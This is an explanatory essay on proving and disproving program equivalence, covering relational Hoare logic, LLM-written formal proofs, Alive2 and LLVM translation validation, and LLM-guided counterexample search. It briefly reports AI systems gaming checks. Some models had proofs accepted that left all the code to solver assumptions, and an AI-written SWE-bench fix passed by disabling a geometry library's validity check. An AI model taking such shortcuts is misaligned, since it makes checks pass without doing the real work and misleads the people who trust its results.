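As Ciobâcă and colleagues point out, Tony Hoare remarked in 1969 that proving two programs equivalent might be easier than proving one program correct. Hoare's logic makes claims about a single piece of code: if its variables satisfy one condition before it runs, they satisfy another afterwards. Relational Hoare logic, which Nick Benton published in 2004, makes claims about two pieces of code at once. A claim has the form

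C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′

where Φ and Φ′ are statements about the variables of both pieces. It means that if C and D start from values that satisfy Φ, they either both run forever or both halt with values that satisfy Φ′.

For example, let C be x := x + 1, let D be y := y + 2, and let both Φ and Φ′ be the statement y = 2x. The claim is true because y + 2 = 2(x + 1) whenever y = 2x. The relation still holds after both assignments, even though x and y have different values unless both are 0.

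To prove two whole programs equivalent, we let Φ state that their inputs are equal and Φ′ that their outputs are equal. We then cut the programs into pieces, pair the pieces up, and prove a claim about each pair. Two rules do most of the work of joining the claims together:

- Sequence: if C₁ ~ D₁ leads from Φ to Ψ, and C₂ ~ D₂ leads from Ψ to Φ′, then running C₁ and C₂ alongside D₁ and D₂ leads from Φ to Φ′.
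- Loop: suppose that whenever a statement I holds, the tests of two loops have the same result, and that one pass of each loop preserves I. If the loops start with I true, they either both run forever or both stop, with I still true and both tests false.

The loop rule is sound for much the same reason as Circularity, since both loops make a pass in every round. The hard part is finding an I strong enough for later steps to follow from it but weak enough for the loops to preserve it.

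### A row of the Mandelbrot set

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, give an example where finding I takes some care. Their two programs both do the counting needed to draw one row of the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal. For each pixel, with coordinates cx and cy, a point starts at (0, 0) and moves repeatedly from (x, y) to (x² − y² + cx, 2xy + cy). The program counts the moves until x² + y² reaches a bound, or until there have been maxit moves, and adds up the counts along the row. The plain version is

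```
x, y, m := 0, 0, 0
px, total := 0, 0
while px < width:
    it := 0
    while it < maxit and m < bound:
        x, y := x*x - y*y + cx, 2*x*y + cy
        m := x*x + y*y
        it := it + 1
    total := total + it
    cx := cx + 1;  px := px + 1
    if px < width:  x, y, m := 0, 0, 0
```

and the optimised version is

```
x, y, xx, yy := 0, 0, 0, 0
first := 1;  px, total := 0, 0
while px < width:
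    if first = 0:  x, y, xx, yy := 0, 0, 0, 0
    it := 0;  mag := xx + yy
    while it < maxit and mag < bound:
        y := (x+y)*(x+y) - xx - yy + cy
        x := xx - yy + cx
        xx, yy := x*x, y*y
        mag := xx + yy
        it := it + 1
    total := total + it
    cx := cx + 1;  px := px + 1
    first := 0
```

The optimised version stores x² and y² in xx and yy, and replaces 2xy with (x + y)² − x² − y², so each pass of its inner loop needs three multiplications instead of six. If the optimised version is the target program, the plain one is a good candidate explanation because its inner loop follows the mathematical definition directly.

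The inner loops are easy to align. Each time their conditions are tested, `x`, `y` and `it` have the same values in both programs, `xx` and `yy` hold the squares of `x` and `y`, and `m` equals `mag`. The algebra above shows that one pass preserves these equalities. The outer loops are harder to align because the plain program resets `x` and `y` to 0 at the end of each pixel, while the optimised program resets them at the start of the next one.

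Wang and colleagues trace a run with cx = 1, cy = 0, width = 2, maxit = 3 and bound = 100. On the first pixel, x takes the values 1, 2 and 5, and on the next, where cx = 2, the values 2, 6 and 38. The variables have the following values when the outer loops reach their tests.

| Pixels finished | (x, y), plain | (x, y), optimised | total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (5, 0) | 3 |
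| 2 | (38, 0) | (38, 0) | 6 |

So the invariant for the outer loops can't include "x and y are equal in both programs". The invariant that works has three cases, and in all of them the programs agree on px, total, cx and the inputs that never change.

- First pixel: first = 1, and the variables for the point and its squares are 0 in both programs.
- Reset pending: first = 0 and px < width, and x, y and m are 0 in the plain program. The optimised program's x and y can be anything.
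- After the last pixel: first = 0 and px ≥ width, and x and y are equal in both programs.

The outer loops preserve this invariant. If a pass begins at the first pixel, the optimised program skips its reset, and the variables are already zero in both programs. If a pass begins with a reset pending, the optimised program performs the reset, so its variables are zero too. In both cases, the inner loops start and finish with equal values in the two programs. The plain program then tests whether any pixels remain. If some do, it resets its variables, which puts the two programs in the reset-pending case. If none do, the row is finished and x and y still have the same values in both programs, which the proof also needs.

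### Right answers with a wrong step

Wang and colleagues asked two language models, Opus-5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, three times each whether the programs are equivalent and why. All six answers correctly said that they are. But one answer from Opus-5.5 listed x and y among the variables that are equal at every test of the outer loops. The run above is a counterexample, because at its second test (x, y) is (0, 0) in the first program and (5, 0) in the second.

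GPT-6.1-Sol's answer had a gap at the same place. It stated that the resets "correspond for every pixel that is processed" and then argued by induction over the pixels. The induction depends on how the two programs' variables are related between one reset and the other, which the answer omitted.

Neither fault affects the verdict, and both arguments contain the main idea that the stored squares match and the resets happen in time. But a reader who wanted to be sure would have to find the three-case invariant themselves, which is most of the work of the proof.

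### Language models writing checkable proofs

Wang and colleagues therefore had models write their arguments as derivations in relational Hoare logic. Each step names two pieces of code, a claim about them and the rule that justifies the claim. A checker tests whether the steps follow the rules and fit together, and the automatic solver cvc5 tests whether one statement about the variables implies another. A model that can't derive a claim may state it as an assumption for the solver to validate. Opus-5.5's eventual derivation for the Mandelbrot pair has 87 steps, and it fails the check if the three-case invariant is replaced with the model's informal claim.

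The experiment used 100 pairs of equivalent programs, with each pair written once in each of two small languages, so each of the five models had 200 tasks. One language replaces the usual operators with unfamiliar symbols, such as a square for addition. The other also reverses the tests, so that a loop repeats while its test is false. Wang and colleagues made these changes because they wanted models to work from the supplied definitions rather than from habit. A pair typically had about 42 statements in total. For each task, a model gave a verdict with reasons in ordinary language and, separately, wrote a formal proof.

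| Model | Correct verdicts | Proofs accepted without feedback | Proofs accepted with feedback | Share of code left to assumptions (accepted proofs, no feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% | 16.3% |
| Opus-5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% | 94.1% |

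In each language, every model gave the correct verdict on at least 66% of tasks, and the share of proofs accepted without feedback ranged from 36% to 94%. The verdicts are weak evidence of understanding, because every pair in the benchmark is equivalent and always answering "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The models were also asked only about partial equivalence, which covers runs in which both programs halt, whereas the formal proof had to establish full equivalence. This probably made little difference, since the benchmark's programs were supposed to have loops with an evident limit.

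Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest case of a model with good answers and poor proofs. It gave the correct verdict 97% of the time, and when asked to run both programs by hand on a particular input, it got both outputs right for more than 90% of pairs, but it had the fewest accepted proofs. Across all the models, 377 tasks had a correct verdict and no accepted proof.

Some of these failures have nothing to do with reasoning about programs. Of the 436 proofs that the checker first rejected, 170 were in a format it couldn't parse. Others failed because an invariant omitted a needed fact. In one of GLM-5.3's proofs, the first loop computed weight as counter × factor and the second as counter × 2. These are equal if factor is 2, but the invariant didn't include the condition factor = 2. The solver found a counterexample with counter = −3 and factor = −1, where the first loop gives 3 and the second gives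 −6.

A proof can also fail when all its assumptions are true. In 161 of GPT-6-Luna's first attempts, the solver validated every assumption, but 23 of these attempts still contained a false link between claims. Usually the claims about one pair of pieces and the next were both true, but the earlier claim did not establish enough for the later one to apply.

With feedback from the checker and the solver, the overall acceptance rate rose from 56.4% to about 80%. The models had up to two rounds of corrections, and Wang and colleagues counted the best of the resulting proofs. They did not compare this with giving the models three unassisted attempts, so the extra attempts may account for part of the gain. The experiments cost about $3,900 in total.

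### How much of the proof the model wrote

An accepted proof may contain very little reasoning by the model. Without feedback, 50 of Qwen3.8-27B's 80 accepted proofs and 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 derived nothing about any statement in the programs. These proofs covered all the code with assumptions, which the solver validated. The two models used the loop rule, which requires an invariant, in about 17% of their accepted proofs, compared with 77% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

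GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate even rose on harder pairs for this reason. Wang and colleagues made some pairs harder by inserting one or two needlessly complicated computations. The rate was 28.6% on pairs with no insertions and 50% on pairs with two, but 20 of the 29 proofs accepted for pairs with two derived nothing. GPT-6.1-Sol also derived less as the pairs got harder. It left no assumptions in 60 of its 68 accepted first proofs for pairs without insertions, but in only 16 of 53 for pairs with two.

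Feedback cut the share of code that GLM-5.3 left to assumptions from 77.4% to 23.2%. The share changed much less for GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, which still left about three quarters of the code to assumptions. On the 146 tasks where GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both ended with an accepted proof, assumptions covered 6.6% of the code for GPT-6.1-Sol and 76.6% for GPT-6-Luna. Judged only by whether their proofs were accepted, the two models would look equally good on these tasks.

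Leaving a loop to the solver also means the proof covers a smaller declared domain. An invariant covers any number of passes, whereas the solver normally followed loops for 10 to 80 passes and represented numbers with 16 bits. It used smaller ranges of inputs when it couldn't reach a result. That may well be enough for programs whose loops are short.

Asking the models to check the claims themselves doesn't remove the need for a solver. Their judgements of individual claims matched the solver's 98.8% of the time, but nearly all of the claims were true. The models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver refuted.

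### Checking explanations in ordinary language

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) check a model's reasoning after it has explained that reasoning in prose. A language model extracts the claims from the answer as logical facts, and a program then checks whether those facts support the conclusion. The method validated the reasoning in 13 of 20 explanations of errors involving uninitialised variables. On 20 questions about program equivalence, it caught six of the eight wrong judgements.

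In one of their examples, one version of a line of code calls `has_value()` on an object and the other calls `IsEmpty()`. The model classified the versions as equivalent because functions with these names are conventionally opposites. The functions could behave differently, and the model did not correct its mistake even when given their definitions.

Sistla and colleagues' examples are closer to everyday software than the small languages of the 2026 experiment, and their equivalence questions could reveal when a model was wrong. But they left checking whether the extracted claims are true of the code to future work, so an explanation could pass if its conclusion followed from a false claim about a library function. Wang and colleagues check the claims against the code as well as the links between them, though on far simpler programs.

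Someone who only wants to replace slow code with fast code needs just a correct verdict and good reason to trust it, but someone who wants to understand the fast code can't learn anything from a proof that leaves all the code to a solver. An 87-step derivation is also unpleasant to read, but its central invariant is short. From it, a reader can learn that the variable `first` only stops the optimised program from repeating its opening reset, and that x and y can safely differ between pixels because the next reset removes the difference.

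## A compiler's optimised code checked by a solver

A compiler can introduce errors when it replaces slow code with fast code. LLVM, an open-source compiler for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, has about 2.6 million lines of code, and in *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) consider it impractical to prove all of it correct. Translation validation is a more modest approach, in which a separate tool compares the code before and after each optimisation and tries to prove that the change was safe. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced the approach by checking the translation of a single program into C.

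### Is x + 1 always greater than x?

Suppose a program tests whether x + 1 > x, and the compiler replaces the test with "true". Whether this is correct depends on what happens when x + 1 is too big to store. An 8-bit signed number ranges from −128 to 127. If the arithmetic wraps round, 127 + 1 is −128, so the test is false when x is 127.

| Arithmetic | "x + 1 > x" at x = 127 | Is "true" a correct replacement? |
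|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers of unlimited size | true | Yes |
| 8-bit signed, wraps round | false | No, 127 is a counterexample |
| 8-bit signed, overflow undefined | no defined result | Yes |

The wrapping version agrees with "true" on 255 of its 256 inputs. GNU's C manual gives nearly the same example with `int` variables. C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may treat `i < i + 1` as always true. With the option `-fwrapv`, signed arithmetic wraps, and replacing the comparison with "true" is wrong.

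### Refinement instead of equivalence

If overflow is undefined, "true" is a correct replacement but not an equivalent program, because it has a definite output at 127 and the original doesn't. Compilers rely on a one-way relation called refinement. LLVM distinguishes immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, from poison, a special value that marks an erroneous result such as an overflow. The optimised code refines the original if, for every input:

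- when the original triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the optimised code may do anything;
- when the original returns poison, the optimised code may return anything but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour;
- when the original returns an ordinary value, the optimised code returns the same value.

So "true" refines "x + 1 > x", but the reverse fails when x is 127. According to LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour, a compiler may turn poison into a concrete value "but not the other way around". Lopes and Regehr give an example with division in *Alive2 Part 1*. One function returns x/y, and the other does the same except that it returns 8888 when y is 0. The second refines the first, since division by zero is undefined, but not vice versa.

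Unlike partial equivalence, refinement is safe over a series of changes, because once a result is defined, every later version has to keep it.

Refinement is also a weaker basis for explanation than equivalence. Someone who reads the original code to understand the optimised code can rely on the original wherever it has a defined result, but learns little about other inputs. In effect, the declared domain shrinks to the inputs on which the original is defined. For code with no undefined behaviour, refinement and equivalence are the same.

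### Asking for an input that makes a difference

To check a replacement, we give both pieces of code the same symbolic input, a variable that can stand for any value, and look for a value on which they differ. For the wrapping 8-bit test:

1. Let x be eight unknown bits. Write each output as a formula in x, which gives "x + 1 > x, with wrapping" for the original and "true" for the replacement.
2. Ask an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula about bits and numbers, for an x that makes the two outputs different.
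3. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample. Here it finds 127. If it establishes that none exists, the two pieces are equivalent on every input.

For whole numbers of unlimited size, step 2 is to find an x with x + 1 ≤ x. Subtracting x from both sides gives 1 ≤ 0, so there is no such x. To check refinement, we add the condition that the original's result is defined. When overflow is undefined, this condition excludes 127, and no counterexample remains.

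The solver may also run out of time. Bansal's *Automatic Blackbox Equivalence Checking* describes how a typical tool looks first for a proof, then for an input that distinguishes the two programs, and gives up if it finds neither.

### Two circuits joined by XOR

Hardware designers use the same construction for Boolean circuits, which compute with single bits. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. A miter is a larger circuit that feeds the same inputs to two circuits and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, so it outputs 1 on exactly the inputs where the two circuits disagree. If the circuits have several outputs, the miter XORs each matching pair and combines the results with an OR gate.

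For example, take a circuit for NOT (a AND b) and two candidate replacements.

| a, b | NOT (a AND b) | (NOT a) OR (NOT b) | XOR with the original | (NOT a) AND (NOT b) | XOR with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OR version is equivalent to the original because its miter never outputs 1. The AND version has two counterexamples. Solvers often turn questions about programs into this form by expanding each operation on 8-bit or 32-bit numbers into a circuit, a step called bit-blasting. The later work on neural networks uses the same idea but compares two networks, or parts of networks, instead of circuits.

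### Why a finite problem can still be hard

Trying all 2ⁿ possible inputs decides whether two circuits with n input bits are equivalent, but no known method is fast on every pair of circuits. If two circuits differ, some n-bit input is a counterexample, and running both circuits on it confirms this quickly. Circuit equivalence is therefore in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every no answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. NP is the corresponding class for yes answers.

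Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is also coNP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm can translate every other question in coNP into it. The proof resembles the one with A and Z. A circuit C with one output is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 0 exactly if no input makes C output 1. Deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete, so a fast general test for equivalence would give fast methods for everything in NP, and such a test can exist only if P = NP.

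As with total programs, differences between circuits are easier to confirm than equivalences. Every difference has a short certificate, but unless NP = coNP, no proof system has short proofs of all true equivalences.

These results are about the worst case. Solvers settle many practical questions in under a second, but they can get stuck on ones that look easy. If we divide x by y, round down and multiply by y, the result is never greater than x, so a compiler can replace a test for this with "true". *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a solver-based checker ran for two hours on the 32-bit version without an answer. Bit-blasting turns the division and multiplication into large circuits, in which the simple algebraic reason is hard to find.

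### Cutting loops short

A formula of fixed size can't describe a loop that may run any number of times. Bounded checkers therefore unroll each loop, copying its body a fixed number of times and ignoring any run that would need more passes. The question is then decidable, but the answer covers only inputs on which both programs finish within the bound.

For example, with 32-bit numbers that wrap round, a check that unrolls the summing loop fewer than 65,536 times would miss the first input on which the loop and its formula differ.

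The right bound also depends on the optimisation. Vectorisation can combine 32 passes of a loop into one, so the checker has to unroll the original 64 times to cover two passes of the new loop. Higher bounds produce bigger formulas, and when Lopes and colleagues increased the bound on LLVM's tests, more checks ran out of time or memory, so fewer optimisations passed. The proofs by invariant described earlier don't need a bound, but somebody has to find the invariant.

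### Alive2 and the LLVM compiler

Alive2 is a bounded checker for LLVM that compares a function before and after an optimisation and needs no changes to the compiler. It splits the refinement check into smaller queries for the solver Z3, such as whether the optimised code returns poison only when the original does.

Alive2's designers aimed for no false alarms, since developers soon ignore a tool that raises many. If a function uses an unsupported feature, Alive2 treats the feature as able to do almost anything. If a counterexample depends on that feature, Alive2 lists the feature instead of reporting an error.

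Lopes and colleagues first ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which has about 36,000 functions that test optimisations of this kind. These tests seldom fail, but many of them check so little that they can miss bugs. Lopes and Regehr explain that a test for turning a division into a shift might check only that the optimised code contains a shift instruction.

Alive2 found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen were due to bugs in Alive2 or to tests designed to fail when an outside tool runs, so Alive2 did not quite meet its goal of no false alarms. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 bugs that were new to the LLVM developers, and 28 had been fixed by publication.

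The largest group, 43 violations, involved undef, an older kind of undefined value that can differ each time the program uses it. LLVM's manual explains why this makes it wrong to replace v × 2 with v + v. The product is always even, but if v is undef, its two uses in the sum might be 3 and 4, which gives 7.

Another bug involved adding four 8-bit numbers. The original code computed ((a + b) + c) + d, with overflow giving poison. The compiler regrouped this as (a + c) + (b + d) to do two additions at once. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the original's running totals are 0, 100 and 0, all in range. The optimised code computes 100 + 100, which overflows and gives poison. With wrapping arithmetic, the overflows would cancel and the result would still be 0, so the developers fixed the bug by making these additions wrap.

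Lopes and colleagues also compiled five applications and checked the function pairs that each round of optimisation had changed. They limited the solver to one minute and one gigabyte of memory per query.

| Program | Proved | Violations | Out of time or memory | Unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
| gzip | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
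| ph7 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite3 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |
| Total | 5,364 | 84 | 5,934 | 12,840 |

Alive2 reached a verdict on only about 22% of these pairs. A longer time limit would have helped little, since raising it from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. The missing features, which engineers can add, were a bigger obstacle.

Most of the 84 violations occurred because LLVM replaced "if x then y else false" with "x and y". These are equivalent as Boolean circuits, but if x is false and y is poison, the original returns false and the replacement returns poison. LLVM's documentation had been vague about how this kind of conditional treats poison. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings, several of which were in use in different parts of the compiler. A solver can check equivalence or refinement only against a definition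 of what the code means, so part of their work was getting developers to agree on one.

Alive2 detected 29 of 36 randomly chosen bugs that other people had reported. Of the seven it missed, five were due to a simplifying assumption about memory, one to an infinite loop, and one to a loop that needed about 65,000 passes.

A verdict of "no counterexample exists" is also only as reliable as the solver. Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* reports that a solver gave a wrong answer during experiments with Dynamo, a tool that compares LLVM code with machine code.

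### Tracing a difference to its cause

A counterexample proves that two programs differ, but it can be hard to see why. In *Automatic Rootcausing for Program Equivalence Failures in Binaries*, Lahiri, Sinha and Hawblitzel studied pairs of machine-code programs that Microsoft's .NET compiler produced from the same source in different modes. The run that shows a difference can be hundreds of lines long, and most of its instructions affect the output in some way.

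They define a root cause as a pair of assignments, one in each program. Replacing the value assigned in the second program with the value assigned in the first makes the two programs equivalent. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples.

```
First binary:             Second binary:
r := memory[x]            r := memory[x]
call f(r)                 call f(r)
call g(r)                 r := memory[x]
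                          call g(r)
```

Suppose memory[x] starts as 5 and f changes it to 6. The first binary then calls g with 5 and the second calls it with 6. If the second binary's later load receives the 5 that the first binary loaded, the difference disappears, so the tool reports these two loads as the root cause. An engineer can then check whether f can change memory[x]. In this example it can't. The compiler's optimisation correctly relied on that fact, but the checker didn't have it and so raised a false alarm.

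The tool uses the counterexample to narrow its search. If two assignments compute the same value in the failing run, swapping them changes nothing in that run, so the tool can skip the pair.

Sometimes no single pair is enough. In another example, the two compilers stored an object's fields at different positions, so several assignments needed a new value. Lahiri and colleagues therefore also tried weaker requirements. Under one, the repair only has to work along the path that the first program takes in the counterexample. Under the weakest, it only has to make the programs match at the earliest point where they should match but don't, such as a procedure call. On 46 pairs of binaries, the full requirement gave a root cause for 15, the single-path version for 18 and the weakest version for 34. The weakest version doesn't show that the rest of the programs match, but it gives an engineer a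 place to start.

### Compiler proofs that a small checker accepts

Trivet, a tool by Liao and colleagues, removes the need to trust a solver. An ordinary program first divides the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour could occur, and proves the routine ones. The language model GPT-5.5 then tries to prove the rest, while a parallel process uses it to look for a counterexample. The kernel of Lean, a small program that checks each step of a formal proof, must accept the result, whether it is a proof or a counterexample.

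Trivet settled 147 of 148 LLVM optimisations, proving all 74 correct ones and refuting 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Half of the optimisations did not specify the size of the numbers, so one proof covers every permitted size, whereas Alive2 has to check each size separately. Some replaced a loop with a loop-free calculation, and their proofs hold for any number of passes through the loop.

Of 30 correct optimisations with fixed sizes and no loops, Trivet proved all and Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Alive2, since Liao and colleagues chose half of the optimisations because Alive2 could not finish them in ten seconds. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes, so it makes sense to try the solver first. Trivet proved the division example in under six minutes. In Liao and colleagues' cost comparison,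 a loop-free proof averaged about $1.50 and a refutation about eight cents.

In the case that Trivet failed to settle, the optimisation replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. This is correct for all ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 because it never uses x, while the product is poison. The model didn't find this counterexample in five attempts. Trivet also can't yet replace Alive2 on programs like SQLite, because it handles only whole-number arithmetic and a simple type of loop, and doesn't support memory operations.

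### Code rewritten by AI agents

A compiler applies optimisations that people wrote in advance, but an AI agent can invent a new algorithm. Solver-based checkers often can't verify such changes. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, note that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs for one AI system that rewrites loops. They instead had agents write each faster function together with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the original. The original serves as the specification, so nobody has to describe separately what the code should do.

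For 156 of 189 small functions, the agents produced a faster version that was proved equivalent. The median speed-up over all 189 was about 12%, but the three largest, up to 128,292-fold, came from replacing loops that add up numbers with formulas, much as n(n + 1)/2 replaces the summing loop. In such cases the optimised code is also a good explanation of the original.

In other cases the slow version is easier to understand. One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, the answer is 3, from 1, 2, 5. The original tries both taking and skipping each number, which can create 2ⁿ branches for a list of n numbers. The agent's version works backwards and records in a table the length of the longest increasing subsequence starting at each position, which gives 2, 3, 2, 1 for this list. It was more than 4,000 times faster. To prove the two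 versions equivalent, the agent had to relate every table lookup to the original's recursive search, for every remaining part of the list and every possible preceding number.

Ye and colleagues also wanted to optimise real applications, few of which are written in Lean. They had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and then optimise 17 of the translations. The agents produced 92 proved rewrites, which made the Lean versions faster in 47 of 51 scenarios, but the original programs were still faster than the optimised Lean versions in 48.

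The proofs show that the optimised Lean code is equivalent to the Lean translation, but only tests compare the translation with the original program. The translations of 40 programs passed 16,345 of the 18,642 hidden tests that the originals passed, or about 88%. Each failed test is a counterexample to the translation's equivalence with the original, and optimised code proved equivalent to a faulty translation has the same faults.

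## Code that passed its tests and was still different

Most programmers who rewrite a piece of code run the old tests on the new version and, if it passes, treat the two as equivalent without proof. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often this goes wrong. They asked six language models to speed up or simplify Python programs without changing what the programs do. They then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, a technique known as differential fuzzing. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 differed from the original on at least one input, and 202 of those had passed all of the benchmarks' own tests.

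The models were old ones such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o, so the overall rate probably doesn't hold for current models. But tests that miss a fifth of the differences are a problem whoever writes the code. More tests didn't obviously help. The benchmark with about 21 tests per problem missed 22.4% of the faulty rewrites, and the one with 3 missed 21.7%, though the first benchmark's programs were also more complex.

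### A language model looks for the difference

A solver looks for a counterexample by turning both programs into formulas. Someone who reads the two programs can often just guess where they might differ. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, give this job to a language model. Their method, ProbeGen, is a loop:

1. The model reads the source code of both versions and writes a short program that generates inputs.
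2. ProbeGen runs both versions on these inputs and compares the outputs.
3. If the outputs differ on some input, the search stops with that counterexample.
4. Otherwise, the model sees the inputs it tried and the outputs they gave, and writes new ones.

This is easier than writing ordinary unit tests, which need the correct output as well as the input.

In one task, a character starts in the top left corner of a grid, where 0 is a safe cell and 1 is a hole. It follows a list of directions, walking at least one step in each, and the program must decide whether it can reach the bottom right corner. One solution passed the benchmark's tests even though its loops allowed the character to walk zero steps. The model's first two inputs gave the same outputs in this solution and the benchmark's own. It then tried the directions right, bottom, bottom, right on this grid:

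```
0 0 1
0 1 0
0 0 0
```

After one step right, the character is above a hole and cannot go down, so the benchmark's solution returned False. The faulty solution skipped that step, followed a path down the left side and along the bottom, and returned True.

The model chose this grid for the wrong reason. Its explanation was that the benchmark's solution might stop too early, and it didn't mention the zero steps. The counterexample still holds because running both programs confirms it, however it was found, whereas a false step would invalidate a proof.

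ProbeGen can also branch by sampling several sets of inputs at each stage. Allamanis and Yin ran a large search on 600 solutions, with up to five branches at each of five stages, and found differences in 449. More rounds of feedback generally helped more than extra branches, though a little branching kept the model from getting stuck on one idea. Their main experiment used three branches at the first stage, two from each of those at the second, and one from each after that. With four stages, this takes at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 calls to the model.

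### How many passing programs it refuted

The main experiment used LBPP, a benchmark of Python tasks, each with unit tests and a correct solution. Allamanis and Yin had various models write about 10,000 solutions, and compared ProbeGen with the unit tests and with Hypothesis, a tool that generates random inputs. Hypothesis had three minutes of processor time per solution. The table covers the solutions that both methods in a pair could run.

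| Methods compared | Both accept | Only the unit tests reject | Only ProbeGen rejects | Only Hypothesis rejects | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and ProbeGen | 33.6% | 5.9% | 10.8% | – | 49.7% |
| Unit tests and Hypothesis | 10.8% | 7.6% | – | 28.2% | 53.4% |
| Hypothesis and ProbeGen | 9.3% | – | 7.9% | 22.5% | 60.4% |

In the first row, 44.4% of solutions passed the unit tests, and ProbeGen refuted 24.3% of those, or 10.8% of all solutions. Allamanis and Yin lower the 24.3% to 18.7% after allowing for counterexamples that shouldn't count. To produce a wide variety of mistakes, the models were prompted to write as, for example, a "careless" or "incompetent" member of some profession, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary code is wrong.

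ProbeGen also missed differences that the unit tests caught in 5.9% of solutions. Since calls to a model cost far more than running tests, it makes sense to use ProbeGen only on code that has passed the tests. Hypothesis rejected many more solutions than ProbeGen, but many of its counterexamples were inputs that the task was not meant to cover.

Programs known to differ allow a fairer comparison of random and directed search. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,535 pairs of programs from a programming competition. Each pair contains a programmer's last wrong answer to a problem and their first right one. The Mokav tool also has a language model propose inputs and revise them using the results. With GPT-3.5, it found an input on which the two programs gave different outputs for 58.9% of the pairs in the first round and 81.7% within ten rounds. Pynguin, which generates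 tests by evolutionary search, did so for 4.9%. Asking GPT-3.5 once for 100 inputs, based on only one of the two programs, did so for 37.3%.

Most of Mokav's advantage came from the example input in its prompt, which shows the format the programs expect. The two programs agree on this input, and the prompt also includes their output and any differences in their variables during the run. Removing the output and the variables lowered the success rate only to 79.4%, but removing the example input as well lowered it to 26.3%, because the model often couldn't determine the number or type of inputs the programs took.

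### Counterexamples outside the declared domain

Suppose two programs test whether a number is prime. Given −7, one returns False and the other raises an error. This refutes their equivalence only if −7 is in the declared domain, which a task that just says "test whether n is prime" doesn't specify. Allamanis and Yin call a counterexample spurious if it relies on behaviour that the task leaves unspecified. Many of the spurious ones they found broke an unstated precondition, for example by using a negative number of students as input. Others came from comparing outputs too strictly. If a task asks which positions in a list have some property, [3, 4] and [4, 3] are both correct.

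A language model filtered out counterexamples that it classified as spurious. Without this filter, ProbeGen would have refuted about 43% of the solutions that passed their unit tests, instead of 24.3%. Two authors then checked a sample of the counterexamples that the filter had kept and judged 77.1% of them genuine, which lowers the 24.3% to a corrected figure of 18.7%. The correction doesn't account for genuine counterexamples that the filter removed.

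The two authors sometimes disagreed, for example about a function that counts how often one string occurs in another, ignoring case. In its fourth round, ProbeGen found that the benchmark's solution counted three occurrences of ΣΣ in ΣΣΣΣ, while another solution counted one. The Greek letter sigma has a different lower-case form at the end of a word, so converting the whole text to lower case first gives σσσς, which contains σς only once. Allamanis and Yin say this difference might not matter in a student exercise but could in software used in several countries.

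Declaring the domain in advance prevents most such disputes. Programming competitions state the limits on every input, and *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a validator program to enforce them. Before attacking anyone's code, the system tests the validator with illegal inputs it should reject and unusual legal inputs it should accept, and repairs any mistakes. Experts checked 600 of the resulting counterexamples and found all of them valid.

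Everyday software rarely has such precise limits. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found that 29.6% of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests for bugs in real Python projects behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. Some were plainly wrong. One fix for a geometry library stopped a false error about imaginary coordinates by switching off the check, so the library then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. But a fix may differ from the developers' version and still do what the users need. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a manual inspection of 77 of the differing fixes classed 22 as incorrect, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain.

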